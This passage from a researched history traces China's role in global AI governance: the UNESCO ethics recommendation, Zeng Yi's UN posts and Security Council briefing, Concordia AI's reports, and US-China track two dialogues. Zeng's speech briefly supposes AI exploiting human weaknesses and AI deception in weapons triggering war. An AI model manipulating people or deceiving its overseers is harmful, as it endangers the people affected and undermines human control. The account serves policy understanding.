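Governments took over the draft at the end of 2020. Their negotiators met online in April and June 2021, with about 300 participants from 102 member states and observers. Across the two sessions, they spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time and attended only as an observer, so Chinese delegates had less contact with American officials than the size of the meeting suggests.

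Zeng had joined the drafting group as an independent expert. Within about a year, he contributed to the intergovernmental consultation on the same text "as a representative of China", according to his centre.

China's arguments are mostly unknown. The rapporteur, a Namibian delegate, attributed positions to seven countries by name: Russia, Iran, Britain, Singapore, Japan, Poland and Morocco. Most of them had asked her to record a concern or reservation. China was not among them, so it presumably had no objection that it wanted on the public record.

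The rapporteur did not name the states behind some proposals. For example, a few states wanted the text to oppose "unilateral coercive measures", a diplomatic term for sanctions that countries impose without the UN's approval. China often criticises such sanctions and may have backed the proposal, but Iran is the only supporter UNESCO identifies. Most delegates thought the matter was outside UNESCO's mandate and rejected the proposal.

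Russia and Iran also tried and failed to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights. Global Partners Digital (2021), a group that campaigns for human rights online, had criticised earlier drafts but welcomed the greater prominence of human rights in the final text. China accepted the final text without recorded protest.

### What the members adopted

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out four values, ten principles and eleven areas of policy. All 193 member states agreed to it on 23 November 2021. Under the recommendation, people may choose to leave some decisions to AI, but they remain responsible for the results. A human should have the final say when a decision may be irreversible or a matter of life and death.

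That last rule could apply to a catastrophe, although it seems aimed more at weapons and medicine than at a superintelligent machine. The recommendation's longer-term concern is that AI could challenge people's "special sense of experience and agency", which is about how humans see themselves rather than whether they survive.

The sentence that attracted most attention in China's case says that nobody should use AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". It was missing from the corresponding paragraph of the experts' September 2020 draft, so it was added while governments were involved and China could have objected. Biometric Update's *AI ethics keeps getting more complex and surprising*, citing Politico, reported that China's endorsement surprised AI ethicists around the world. According to South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*, Gabriela Ramos, the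 UNESCO official who spoke for the recommendation, called such uses invasive but did not single out any country.

China had little to lose by endorsing the recommendation. It is not binding, and at Russia's request the negotiators added that states would apply it "on a voluntary basis". China could also deny that the sentence described its social credit system, since that system did not give each citizen a single score. It could welcome other parts of the text, such as a requirement to respect national sovereignty in the use of data. China's endorsement is therefore poor evidence of how its government intended to use AI, though it shows that Beijing was willing to join a global text containing language that critics would use against it.

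### One scientist, many seats

China's presence in these expert groups depended heavily on Zeng. According to BrainCog, he joined the WHO's group in 2019, UNESCO's drafting group in 2020, and UNESCO's group for implementing the recommendation in 2022. In China, he held posts at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and BAAI and, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, was also a chief scientist at Tsinghua's I-AIIG.

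Each appointment probably made it easier for the same expert to get the next one. A UN official looking for a Chinese specialist in AI ethics would have found someone who wrote in English, knew the procedures and already had a Chinese ministry's approval. A long list of Chinese seats on international bodies can therefore exaggerate how many Chinese experts were involved.

Unlike most ethics advisers, Zeng also ran a laboratory, and he turned some of the UNESCO work into software. His centre built a tool that looks for links between World Heritage sites in different cultures, an online service that checks projects against AI principles, and a collection of examples of AI serving the UN's development goals. None of these projects dealt with the loss of control over AI, which he asked about in his survey of Chinese opinion in the same period.

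He also moved into arms control. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research lists him as a non-resident senior fellow and the founder of a network on defence AI. This work was useful preparation for his address to the body in the summer of 2023.

### The Security Council briefing

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI. Britain held the Council's presidency that month and had made the meeting one of its main events, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published the day before. The briefers were António Guterres, the UN secretary-general; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Zeng, who spoke by video link.

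The UN Security Council's verbatim record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), shows that Zeng described his speech as a personal view. He began with familiar material from his UNESCO years, saying that researchers had applied AI to education and health care but had done much less on biodiversity, climate or peace. He also described his centre's tool for comparing World Heritage sites.

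He then argued that existing AI, including generative AI, only processes information and understands nothing, so nobody should trust it with life-and-death decisions or diplomatic negotiations. He objected to chatbots using phrases such as "I think", because there is no "I" in the model, and said that AI "should never, ever pretend to be human". The Swiss representative later repeated those words with approval.

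In the speech, he warned, "Both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of causing human extinction". He attributed the near-term risk to people having no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses, and said such a system would not know what humans, life and death are. In the long term, he said, the risk exists because nobody has given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humanity, and finding one could take decades.

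Zeng's long-term argument resembles Western researchers' worries about alignment. In his near-term argument, a program can manipulate people without understanding them, as a recommendation algorithm does, but he did not explain how this would lead to extinction rather than a lesser disaster. His mention of AI in weapons and of nuclear decisions suggests that a machine's error or deception could start a war.

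He asked the Council to consider a working group of experts on AI for peace and security. He also wanted humans to have real control over weapons, which meant, among other things, not overloading operators with information. He said humans should always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

Zeng's warning was blunter than Clark's. Clark talked about biological weapons, unpredictable systems and the need for governments to test AI models, but did not mention extinction. Guterres did refer to "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", and Mozambique's deputy foreign minister proposed a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. Two years earlier, UNESCO's members had adopted a recommendation whose safety principle mentioned no such danger. Discussion of AI risk at the UN had changed considerably since then, more likely because of ChatGPT than because of anything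 UNESCO's experts did.

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, thanked both outside briefers for their insights and did not repeat the word "extinction". But he wanted to keep AI from "running away from us like a wild horse", prevent risks beyond human control, and make sure people could press a "pause button" at critical moments. This official Chinese statement touched on loss of control three months before Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. Zhang did not attribute any of this to Zeng, and the Governance Expert Committee had already called for human control of AI in 2021.

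Zhang Jun also complained that certain developed countries were forming "exclusive small clubs" to hold back other countries' technology. Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, had just named the OECD, the Global Partnership and the G7 as important partners, and China belonged to none of them. Beijing preferred the UN but evidently still minded being left out.

In the same speech, Cleverly announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety that autumn. The Council's presidency usually proposes the briefers, so the British government probably chose Zeng or at least approved him. It could have known of him through his joint centre with Cambridge. By July, British officials had heard a Chinese scientist with several official posts talk openly about the summit's central subject.

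### The UN advisory body

Guterres told the Council that he was setting up an advisory board on AI, and he announced its members on 26 October 2023. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists 39 people, two of them Chinese: Zeng and Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing. Two weeks later, Global Times published *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023), an interview with Zhang Linghan about the Bletchley Declaration and global governance.

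The appointment came six days after the Ditchley Park meeting ended and six days before the start of the Bletchley Park summit, where Zeng chaired a roundtable. That was too late to explain much about that autumn's events, so the appointment is better understood as another result of the same reputation.

The list shows how seats on these bodies connected people. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher who had chaired the bureau of UNESCO's drafting group (University of Pretoria, 2021), was also on the new body. Other members included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and executives from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Zeng had worked with Ruttkamp-Bloem on a long negotiated text and already knew researchers at Cambridge.

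Chinese organisers later drew on some of these contacts. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) lists Zhang Linghan; Edson Prestes, a Brazilian member of UNESCO's drafting group; and Jimena Viveros Alvarez, a Mexican lawyer who served with both Chinese members on the UN body. Zeng has co-chaired the conference's AI committee since 2024.

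In February 2026, Guterres's candidates for the UN's next expert group on AI, an independent scientific panel, included two other Chinese specialists: Song Haitao, who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a cloud computing expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering (China Daily, 2026).

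## Concordia AI

Brian Tse, who attended the Bletchley Park summit, ran Concordia AI, an organisation that was only a few years old and built no AI models. Zeng Yi, who also attended, held several UN appointments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* lists the other Chinese participants from outside the government as representatives of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a huge state research institution, and of Alibaba and Tencent, two of the largest companies in China.

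Britain's reasons for inviting Concordia AI are not public. The most likely explanation is that Tse had known Western AI safety researchers for about five years, and that hardly any other Chinese group outside the state, universities and technology companies worked on catastrophic risk.

### Founding, legal form and money

Tse founded the organisation in Beijing, but it is unclear exactly when. In *Chinese AI*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said he started it around the time he worked with BAAI on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. If he meant the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019, Concordia AI probably dates from 2019 or soon after.

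It was originally called Concordia Consulting but was using the name Concordia AI by the summer of 2023, when its newsletter began. Some foreign readers still used the old name that October. Its Chinese name, Anyuan (安远), combines the first character of *anquan* with a character meaning "far".

*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by Concordia AI, describes the organization as a "certified social enterprise" and the only one in China that focuses on AI safety and governance. A social enterprise is a business with a social purpose, but the term does not indicate whether Concordia AI is registered as a company or a nonprofit.

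According to the same document's page on conflicts of interest, no government or political group funds Concordia AI or is affiliated with it, and it has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. The document does not name the companies, give any amounts or mention whether private donors contribute, so outsiders cannot tell how much Concordia AI depends on the Chinese companies whose safety practices it reports on.

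The size of the staff is not public either, but the backgrounds of some members are. Kwan Yee Ng, who worked on the 2024 report, studied at the London School of Economics and Peking University. She was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then worked with the international relations scholar Wang Jisi in Beijing (the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*). Her co-author Jason Zhou had researched Chinese data and cybersecurity policy for the US-China Business Council and held a Schwarzman scholarship at Tsinghua (DigiChina's *Jason Zhou*).

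### Tse's career

Tse graduated from the University of Hong Kong. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2023), a biography from a Singapore conference, says that he was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety. Tse says he started in AI around 2015, when he was at Tsinghua and at a startup that made deep learning hardware. AlphaGo's victories then got him interested in how societies should govern AI.

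This took him to Britain, where he became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford University. He presented his work at Google DeepMind in London. He was also a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include many large AI companies, and around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. These roles were part-time or temporary, but they introduced him to several organisations that later shaped the Western debate on frontier AI.

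Tse kept up a Chinese career at the same time. He co-edited *Global Perspective on AI Governance*, published by Tongji University Press in Shanghai. According to the Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse*, he has spoken at Tsinghua and Peking University as well as at Stanford and Oxford. Wendell Wallach, an American ethicist who sat on I-AIIG's academic committee, said in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that he had known Tse for many years from AI ethics meetings in China and elsewhere.

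Tse also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, published *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems* (Todd and Tse, 2018), which told the movement's members that few of them knew much about China and that building expertise on the country could be a valuable career. The organisation's later *China-related AI safety and governance* suggests that as of 2021 only about 100 people worldwide worked full time on coordination between China and the West on AI. The figure is a guess based on another guess, but even if it is several times too low, most of these people could have known one another.

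### The early case for cooperation

In January 2019, Tse spoke at a conference on beneficial AGI. The title of his slides, *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI*, adapts one of Xi Jinping's foreign policy slogans. He argued that AGI was a serious possibility in the coming decades and carried significant risks, and that China and the West could both gain from working together on it.

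To show that influential Chinese people took AGI seriously, Tse quoted Huang Tiejun, Zhou Zhihua, Zhao Tingyang and Zeng Yi. Few Westerners had read their views on AGI. Tse also quoted Xi's call for deeper international cooperation on AI, but Xi was talking about law, security, employment, ethics and governance, not AI escaping human control. The slides are therefore stronger evidence that Chinese scholars were worried about AGI than that Chinese leaders were.

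Tse recommended joint research on AI safety, Chinese membership of international industry alliances, closer contact between machine learning researchers, and work on the common ground between Chinese and foreign ethical principles. He also listed a "Track II dialogue in AGI safety" between China and the United States as a topic to pursue, nearly five years before the Ditchley Park meeting.

In a longer talk later in 2019, Tse discussed accidents, misuse and competition separately. On accidents, he wanted companies and researchers in different countries to test the safety of their systems against the same benchmarks. On misuse, he suggested common rules about which research to publish, because a model that one laboratory withheld as too dangerous might be released elsewhere.

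Tse illustrated the effect of competition with the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but he said engineers had turned off its emergency braking because they feared its oversensitivity would make them look bad beside their competitors. Governments racing to build AI could make the same trade-off on a larger scale. He admitted that arms control offered only limited help, because a country could promise not to be the first to use a certain kind of AI, but nobody knew how to check that it had kept the promise.

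Tse also reported that Fu Ying had said Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed that AI poses a threat to humankind. If he quoted her correctly, Fu was discussing such a threat several years before ChatGPT, although she may have been thinking of military AI.

When an audience member asked whether any progress was possible without the Communist Party, Tse objected to the premise. "I can just smell the assumptions," he said. He did not think government involvement was necessarily bad, and he would have been happy with an AI safety conference at Tsinghua with official support. He had omitted industrial espionage, civil liberties and the links between China's civilian and military research from the talk, saying they deserved their own discussion. These are among the main reasons Western governments hesitate to cooperate with China on AI, so his case was incomplete without them.

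### Translations, advice and meetings

Concordia AI translates work on AI between Chinese and English. Its staff translated several Western works on alignment into Chinese to advertise an early lecture series on the subject, whose speakers included Max Tegmark and the American researcher Paul Christiano. It also set up a website for English readers called Chinese Perspectives on AI, with writings on AI risk by Zeng and others. In August 2023, Concordia AI led the translation of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' model AI law for DigiChina, which allowed foreign specialists to comment on the proposal within weeks.

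Its advice to Chinese laboratories is harder to assess because most of it is private. The clearest example is a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI, which it wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025. Tse called it the first comprehensive framework of this kind in China. Concordia AI's staff also contributed to a technical report that applied the framework to more than 20 models in seven areas of risk. There is no comparable evidence that its advice had changed any laboratory's practices before the Bletchley Park summit.

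Concordia AI, though independent of government funding, also became deputy chief expert of the safety governance committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Four government departments, including MOST and the CAC, set up the alliance in 2017. The committee passes companies' views on to policymakers.

Concordia AI's best-known meeting was the safety forum at BAAI's June 2023 conference. It also organised a fellowship programme on AI safety and alignment, which it described as the first in China. At the December 2023 forum in Hong Kong, Tse moderated a discussion on how to test frontier models and how much to spend on safety research. According to Concordia AI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, one of the speakers, had warned that the most advanced models might be unsuitable for open release. His position differed from that of many Chinese developers, who release their models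 openly.

The English newsletter has covered Chinese policy, research and expert opinion since the summer of 2023. By May 2024 it had more than 700 subscribers, including people at AI companies, governments and think tanks.

### *State of AI Safety in China*

On 23 October 2023, nine days before the summit opened, Concordia AI published *State of AI Safety in China*, a report of about 160 pages. Concordia AI believed this was the first attempt to survey the subject comprehensively. The report draws on laws and policy documents, research papers, experts' public statements, companies' accounts of their own safety measures, and opinion polls.

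| Subject | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Domestic rules | Regulators could adapt the algorithm registry, security reviews and ethics reviews to frontier risks, but were not yet using them for this |
| International policy | China wanted cooperation on AI and clearly preferred to discuss it at the UN |
| Technical research | At least 13 notable laboratories had published preprints on safety in the past year, but Chinese tests did not focus on dangerous capabilities |
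| Expert views | A few experts expressed worries from 2016, more did so after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and the subject became common in 2023 |
| Company practice | Developers were largely passive about frontier risks and mostly tested for truthfulness and toxic content |
| Public opinion | Weak evidence suggested that people saw an existential risk from AGI but still wanted it |

Much of the technical research dealt with robustness or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This work can make a chatbot more reliable but doesn't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The report also introduced foreign readers to "bottom-line thinking", a Chinese phrase for preparing for the worst case, and compared it to the precautionary principle in European law.

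The count of 13 laboratories was generous, and Concordia AI raised its standard for the 2024 edition, requiring each group to have a researcher listed among the last two or three authors on at least three frontier safety papers. It removed five groups that had published too little relevant work since 2023, merged two others and added four, leaving 11.

Tse gave the 2023 report to other participants at Bletchley Park. Concordia AI also briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including the Brookings Institution, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute. Concordia AI gave no dates for these briefings, so many may have taken place after the summit. The report appeared too late to influence Britain's decision to invite China, and probably too late to affect Tse's own invitation. It was useful at the summit because foreign officials could read an English summary of Chinese policy while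 Chinese officials were in the same building.

Journalists also used the report. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) praised Chinese progress but repeated the report's finding that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research. Sixth Tone is a Chinese state-owned outlet, so the criticism was acceptable in China.

### The alignment survey and the Chinese report

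Concordia AI had two more publications ready that week. On 29 October it released a Chinese-language report on the risks, safety and governance of frontier models at a Boao Forum for Asia event, where Tse moderated a session on AI-generated content. Because the report was in Chinese and came out at a conference about economic development and security, it could reach readers who would not attend a meeting on AI safety.

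*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* followed on 30 October. Its authors included Tse, Ng, their colleague Yawen Duan, and Yang Yaodong, who runs an alignment laboratory at Peking University. Several senior scientists were also authors, including Gao Wen, who had co-written the 2021 paper on strong AI, and Zhu Songchun, who directs an institute for AGI research in Beijing.

The survey divides the field in two. "Forward alignment" covers training a system to do what people intend, for example by learning from their feedback, and to keep doing so in situations unlike those in its training data. "Backward alignment" covers checking and governing the resulting system, which includes testing it, finding out how it works inside, and setting rules for developers. The survey also has a website with tutorials, so it could serve as an introduction for students.

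The survey included no new experiments and could not show that any method would control a superhuman system. For Concordia AI, the main benefit was probably working with people such as Gao, who had briefed Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018. In November and December 2023, Gao wrote two articles for Party newspapers that mentioned the possible "extinction of humanity", according to Concordia AI's 2024 report. He had been writing about such risks since 2021, so his views did not come from the collaboration.

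### Is its picture of China too favourable?

Concordia AI has reasons to present China's record in a good light. It needs official tolerance to work in Beijing, companies pay it for advice, and it can argue for international cooperation more easily if foreigners believe that China takes the risks seriously. Carnegie Council introduced its interview with Tse and Ng by saying that AI safety was "much more advanced in China than is generally appreciated".

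The online essay *AI Safety in China* is much less positive. It calls the field "almost nonexistent" in the country apart from a few effective altruists from abroad, and guesses that only 10 to 20 people there have jobs in it. This differs from Concordia AI's list of laboratories partly because a laboratory can publish several safety papers without employing anyone to work on safety full time. Fu Jie, a researcher in Hong Kong who spoke to Sixth Tone, estimated that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety, partly because he could not find enough funding.

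The criticism applies best to *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, an article Tse wrote for the American magazine *Time* in 2025. As evidence, Tse pointed out that Chinese regulators require safety assessments before companies release generative AI, and had recently removed more than 3,500 products that broke the rules. But those rules are mainly about content, not catastrophic risk. Tse does not draw this distinction in the article's opening, although Concordia AI does in its reports.

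Tse also wrote that the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. The 2024 report had found a similar increase, from about six papers a month to nearly 15. Its count includes only research on large models and on AI for science, fields that were growing rapidly. Without a figure for all Chinese papers on such models, the increase does not show that researchers were giving safety a larger share of their attention.

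Concordia AI comes closest to replying on the conflict-of-interest page of its 2024 report, where it accepts that its activities in China and its consulting fees could look like a conflict. It says that its findings are objective and that none of the payments were related to the report. Ng told Carnegie Council that Concordia AI did the work to find out how much China actually cared about the risks of AI. She said that influential people had been describing AI as a zero-sum contest and arguing that China was unlikely to do anything about those risks.

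The contents of the reports are a better defence than the disclosure. The 2024 edition found that DeepSeek had described few concrete safety measures for its latest model, and that three leading developers had published no tests for frontier risks. The payments company Ant Group claimed that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics, which the report called difficult to verify. Jeffrey Ding, who doesn't work for Concordia AI, also told Sixth Tone that China had made substantial progress on safety risks in the past few years. The reports are therefore reasonably reliable on what Chinese institutions have published, while Tse's writing for the American public reads more like advocacy.

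Even an accurate account of Chinese safety work would not satisfy everyone in the United States. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on national security, calls advanced Chinese AI systems "a serious and growing threat". It focuses on what these systems can do and who can download them, and a Chinese laboratory's interest in alignment does little to address those concerns.

### After the summit

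Concordia AI's invitation to Bletchley Park was the first of several. In May 2024 the organisers of the AI summit in Seoul invited it as one of ten academic and civil society organisations, and Tse spoke at the ministers' session. According to its *AI Safety in China #19*, Concordia AI also took part in the Paris summit in early 2025. Ng helped write the international scientific report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio chairs, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists her among its contributors.

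By 2026 Concordia AI had offices in Beijing and Singapore and had begun to test models itself, as well as reporting on other people's research. Its *AI Safety in China* records the launch of a second version of its risk monitoring platform at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 19 July 2026. Concordia AI had reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

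Concordia AI published another edition of *State of AI Safety in China* that July and held a forum at the Shanghai conference, which Xi attended for the first time. The speakers included Bengio, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen.

Tse's position in China has also become more official. GovAI's *Brian Tse* lists him as an adviser to the Shanghai conference and a member of the industry alliance's safety committee. He also advises on AI at a national think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology, a Party-led organisation of scientists. He is still a policy affiliate of GovAI.

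## Unofficial talks between Chinese and Western experts, 2019 to 2023

In January 2019, Brian Tse proposed a track two dialogue between China and the United States on the safety of AGI. That October, Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution began a track two dialogue on AI, but it was about weapons and war. Unofficial talks about the most capable general-purpose models were still rare in 2023.

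### The Brookings and CISS dialogue

Fu Ying of CISS and John Allen, then president of Brookings, started the dialogue as a joint research project. CISS members Xiao and Zhu (2024) write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the organisers jointly decide the topics, format and participants, and hold two rounds a year in third countries. During the pandemic the teams met online, according to Brookings (2025).

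Both think tanks invite official observers and send summary reports to their governments. The dialogue is therefore closer to track 1.5 than its name suggests, and officials in Beijing and Washington could follow it from the start. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both private, funded it, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

The experts first looked for rules on weapons that use AI. They discussed how such weapons identify targets, whether they can comply with international law, and how reliable their training data is. Few real cases existed, so the teams wrote scenarios about autonomous weapons, AI in space and the deep sea, and later about large models that advise commanders in battle.

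A separate US-China dialogue in Thailand in May 2024 used a similar method. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes an exercise with two imaginary countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, in which a faulty algorithm causes one country's weapon to hit a plane and kill the other's pilot. Participants soon realised that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible had already been open about how it made such systems safe. A former American official said this convinced the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss broad principles, that they needed to go into detail.

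The Brookings and CISS teams spent much of their time on vocabulary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published rather than negotiating compromises. By April, a working group had reached consensus on 25 terms, though the two sides still disagreed about how autonomy differs from intelligence.

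According to Brookings, the result, published in August 2024, was a pair of parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese. So the "consensus" probably means each side understood what the other meant by a term, not that both would use it the same way. Even that understanding was useful. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general in the Thailand dialogue, told DefenseScoop that the two sides had talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both wrote down their definitions.

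Brookings also lists three points on which the teams agreed:

- Weapons that use AI should comply with international law, including the rules on sparing civilians and avoiding excessive harm to them.
- People should oversee or control these weapons.
- Humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

None of this bound either government, and the first point merely applies existing law to a new kind of weapon. Xiao and Zhu are less enthusiastic than their American partners and write that the discussions "progressed haltingly" as trust between the two countries declined. Ryan Hass of Brookings likewise said in *From Geneva* (2026) that some meetings seemed to make no progress.

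The dialogue gave Tsinghua four years of practice discussing a sensitive technology with Americans before the autumn of 2023. It did less to prepare the Chinese scientists who went to Ditchley Park. They were mostly computer scientists worried about systems that nobody can control, while the Brookings and CISS teams were national security specialists.

### The Geneva meetings

The companies building frontier models entered unofficial talks with Chinese experts in 2023. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva that July and October, the Financial Times revealed in January 2024. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's summary of the report, *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions.

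The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly on Middle East conflicts, convened the meetings. According to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, the discussions covered investment in safety research and the risks of rapidly advancing AI. Participants also discussed proposals related to the UN Security Council's meeting on AI that July and to the Bletchley Park summit.

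One participant told the Financial Times that nobody could set international standards for AI safety "without agreement between this set of actors". But three of China's largest AI developers, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, did not take part. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend, DailyAI reports. The Western side could describe what its companies did to make models safe. The Chinese side consisted of academics and people from state institutions, who could not commit ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu to the same measures.

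The organisers briefed American, British and Chinese officials before the meetings. Britain therefore had another sign that Chinese institutions were willing to discuss the subject of its summit, and Beijing evidently allowed its experts to attend. This does not show that the Geneva meetings affected either government's decision about Bletchley Park. Preparations for the summit were well advanced by the second meeting, in October.

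### How many dialogues there were

In its May 2024 report, Concordia AI counted eight track 1.5 or track two dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two focused on frontier AI safety and governance, including the series that began at Ditchley Park.

Concordia AI took the figures from a database it compiled. It seems to have counted series rather than individual meetings, since it treats the first two meetings of the Ditchley Park scientists as one dialogue. The total is probably a minimum, because organisers can keep such talks secret, as the organisers of the Geneva talks did for months. The total also covers the six months after Bletchley Park, so some of the eight may have started too late to influence the summit.

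China and the United States alone had at least 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects, so AI was a small part of unofficial dialogue. Most participants in the AI dialogues were foreign policy and military experts, with fewer scientists, people from industry or specialists in fields such as biosecurity. By 2026, Concordia AI's count of track two dialogues had reached 12, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

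### The case for and against

On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley Park summit opened, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published advice for people organising such talks. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) focuses on meetings of mainly technical experts from at least the United States and China about catastrophic risks from misaligned AI.

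They hoped that participants would take a better understanding of the risks back to their institutions, and that personal trust would make later agreements easier. If each country believes that the other will ignore the dangers, both have a reason to neglect safety. A public statement signed by experts from both sides could also help by weakening that belief.

There was little research on AI safety dialogues, so the paper drew on comparable events: the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons; the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists proposed safety rules for genetic engineering; and the cross-cultural workshops on AI ethics that Zeng Yi helped run. It also used handbooks on track two diplomacy and its authors' experience of AI governance.

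This is weak evidence that the talks work. The authors did not search for cases systematically, and people are more likely to write about conferences that seemed to matter. The handbooks mostly deal with violent conflicts, many within a single country. The authors acknowledge most of these limits and tell organisers to depart from the advice where the comparison fails.

They are more specific about what could go wrong.

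| Possible harm | How it could happen | Advice to organisers |
|---|---|---|
| More enthusiasm for powerful AI | Participants hear how capable AI may become and want their own side to have it first | Keep the discussion on safety and away from military uses |
| Less influence for people worried about safety | Critics accuse participants of helping a rival, or officials think they are conducting foreign policy without permission | Invite people from other countries, and make clear that everyone speaks only for themselves |
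| Leaks of useful knowledge | Researchers explain how their systems work in order to discuss how to make them safe | Ban technical specifics, and choose participants who will respect the ban |

Pugwash is an example of how the second harm can arise. It took a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered sympathetic to communism, and President Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance for fear of political attacks. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend funders without a strong political reputation. They also suggest meeting in a neutral country such as Switzerland or Singapore, and letting participants report what people said but not who said it.

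Leaks could lead companies to stop their staff from attending. They could also speed up progress, leaving less time to prepare for dangerous systems, and enable more developers, including reckless ones, to build such systems. A follow-up, IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, adds that participants might reveal how advanced their country's offensive AI is, even if they say nothing about how to build it.

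The advice on leaks conflicts with Guest and colleagues' recommendation that organisers encourage technical discussions. They recommend these because scientists from rival countries find it easier to cooperate on problems that have right answers. But research on making AI safe often overlaps with research on making it more capable. Keeping to general concepts reduces the danger of leaks, but it also excludes some of the scientific work that was supposed to build trust.

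Some participants in military dialogues worry less about what the other side learns. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect intelligence, but did not mind because a report through intelligence channels would get the American message to Beijing faster. This reasoning makes sense when the information shared is a policy position, but hardly when it is the design of a new model.

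Guest and colleagues also expected Chinese participants to have closer links to their government than American participants had to theirs. Such links can limit what participants say, but they also make it more likely that someone in power will hear about the discussion.

### Did the talks lead to official ones?

On 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. People involved in track two dialogues have claimed some credit. A participant in the Thailand dialogue told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been among the results of the Woodside meeting without such dialogues, because the subject was so complicated that officials first had to become comfortable with it. Former officials could pass on what they had learned to old colleagues "over a beer".

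Brookings claims more modestly that its teams worked discreetly, partly to help the governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings and CISS dialogue with helping prepare an official meeting in 2024 on military uses of AI. However, the American government said that meeting was about AI risk and safety, and Xiao and Zhu had expected military AI to be too sensitive for the agenda.

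A former member of the Biden administration gives a different explanation in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. American officials pushed hard to get AI onto the leaders' agenda, and China at first gave them "a cold shoulder", partly because it resented export controls. Beijing changed its mind after realising that other countries expected the two powers to show leadership and that it had little to lose by talking.

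Both accounts come from people with a reason to stress their own side's work, and both could be partly right. But Brookings and CISS had been meeting since before Biden took office, so their dialogue alone had not made Beijing willing to talk. Bletchley Park is another possible cause, since the two governments had just shown there that they could sign a text on AI risk together. The unofficial talks probably made the agreement easier to reach, but there is no good evidence that they caused it.

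The official meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce. China sent officials from the foreign ministry, MOST, the CAC, two other government bodies and the Party's foreign affairs office, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024).

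Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, and that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady relations with Washington. The Americans, by contrast, treated them as a matter of national security and technology. Chinese officials also used the meeting to press for looser limits on technology exports, according to China-US Focus.

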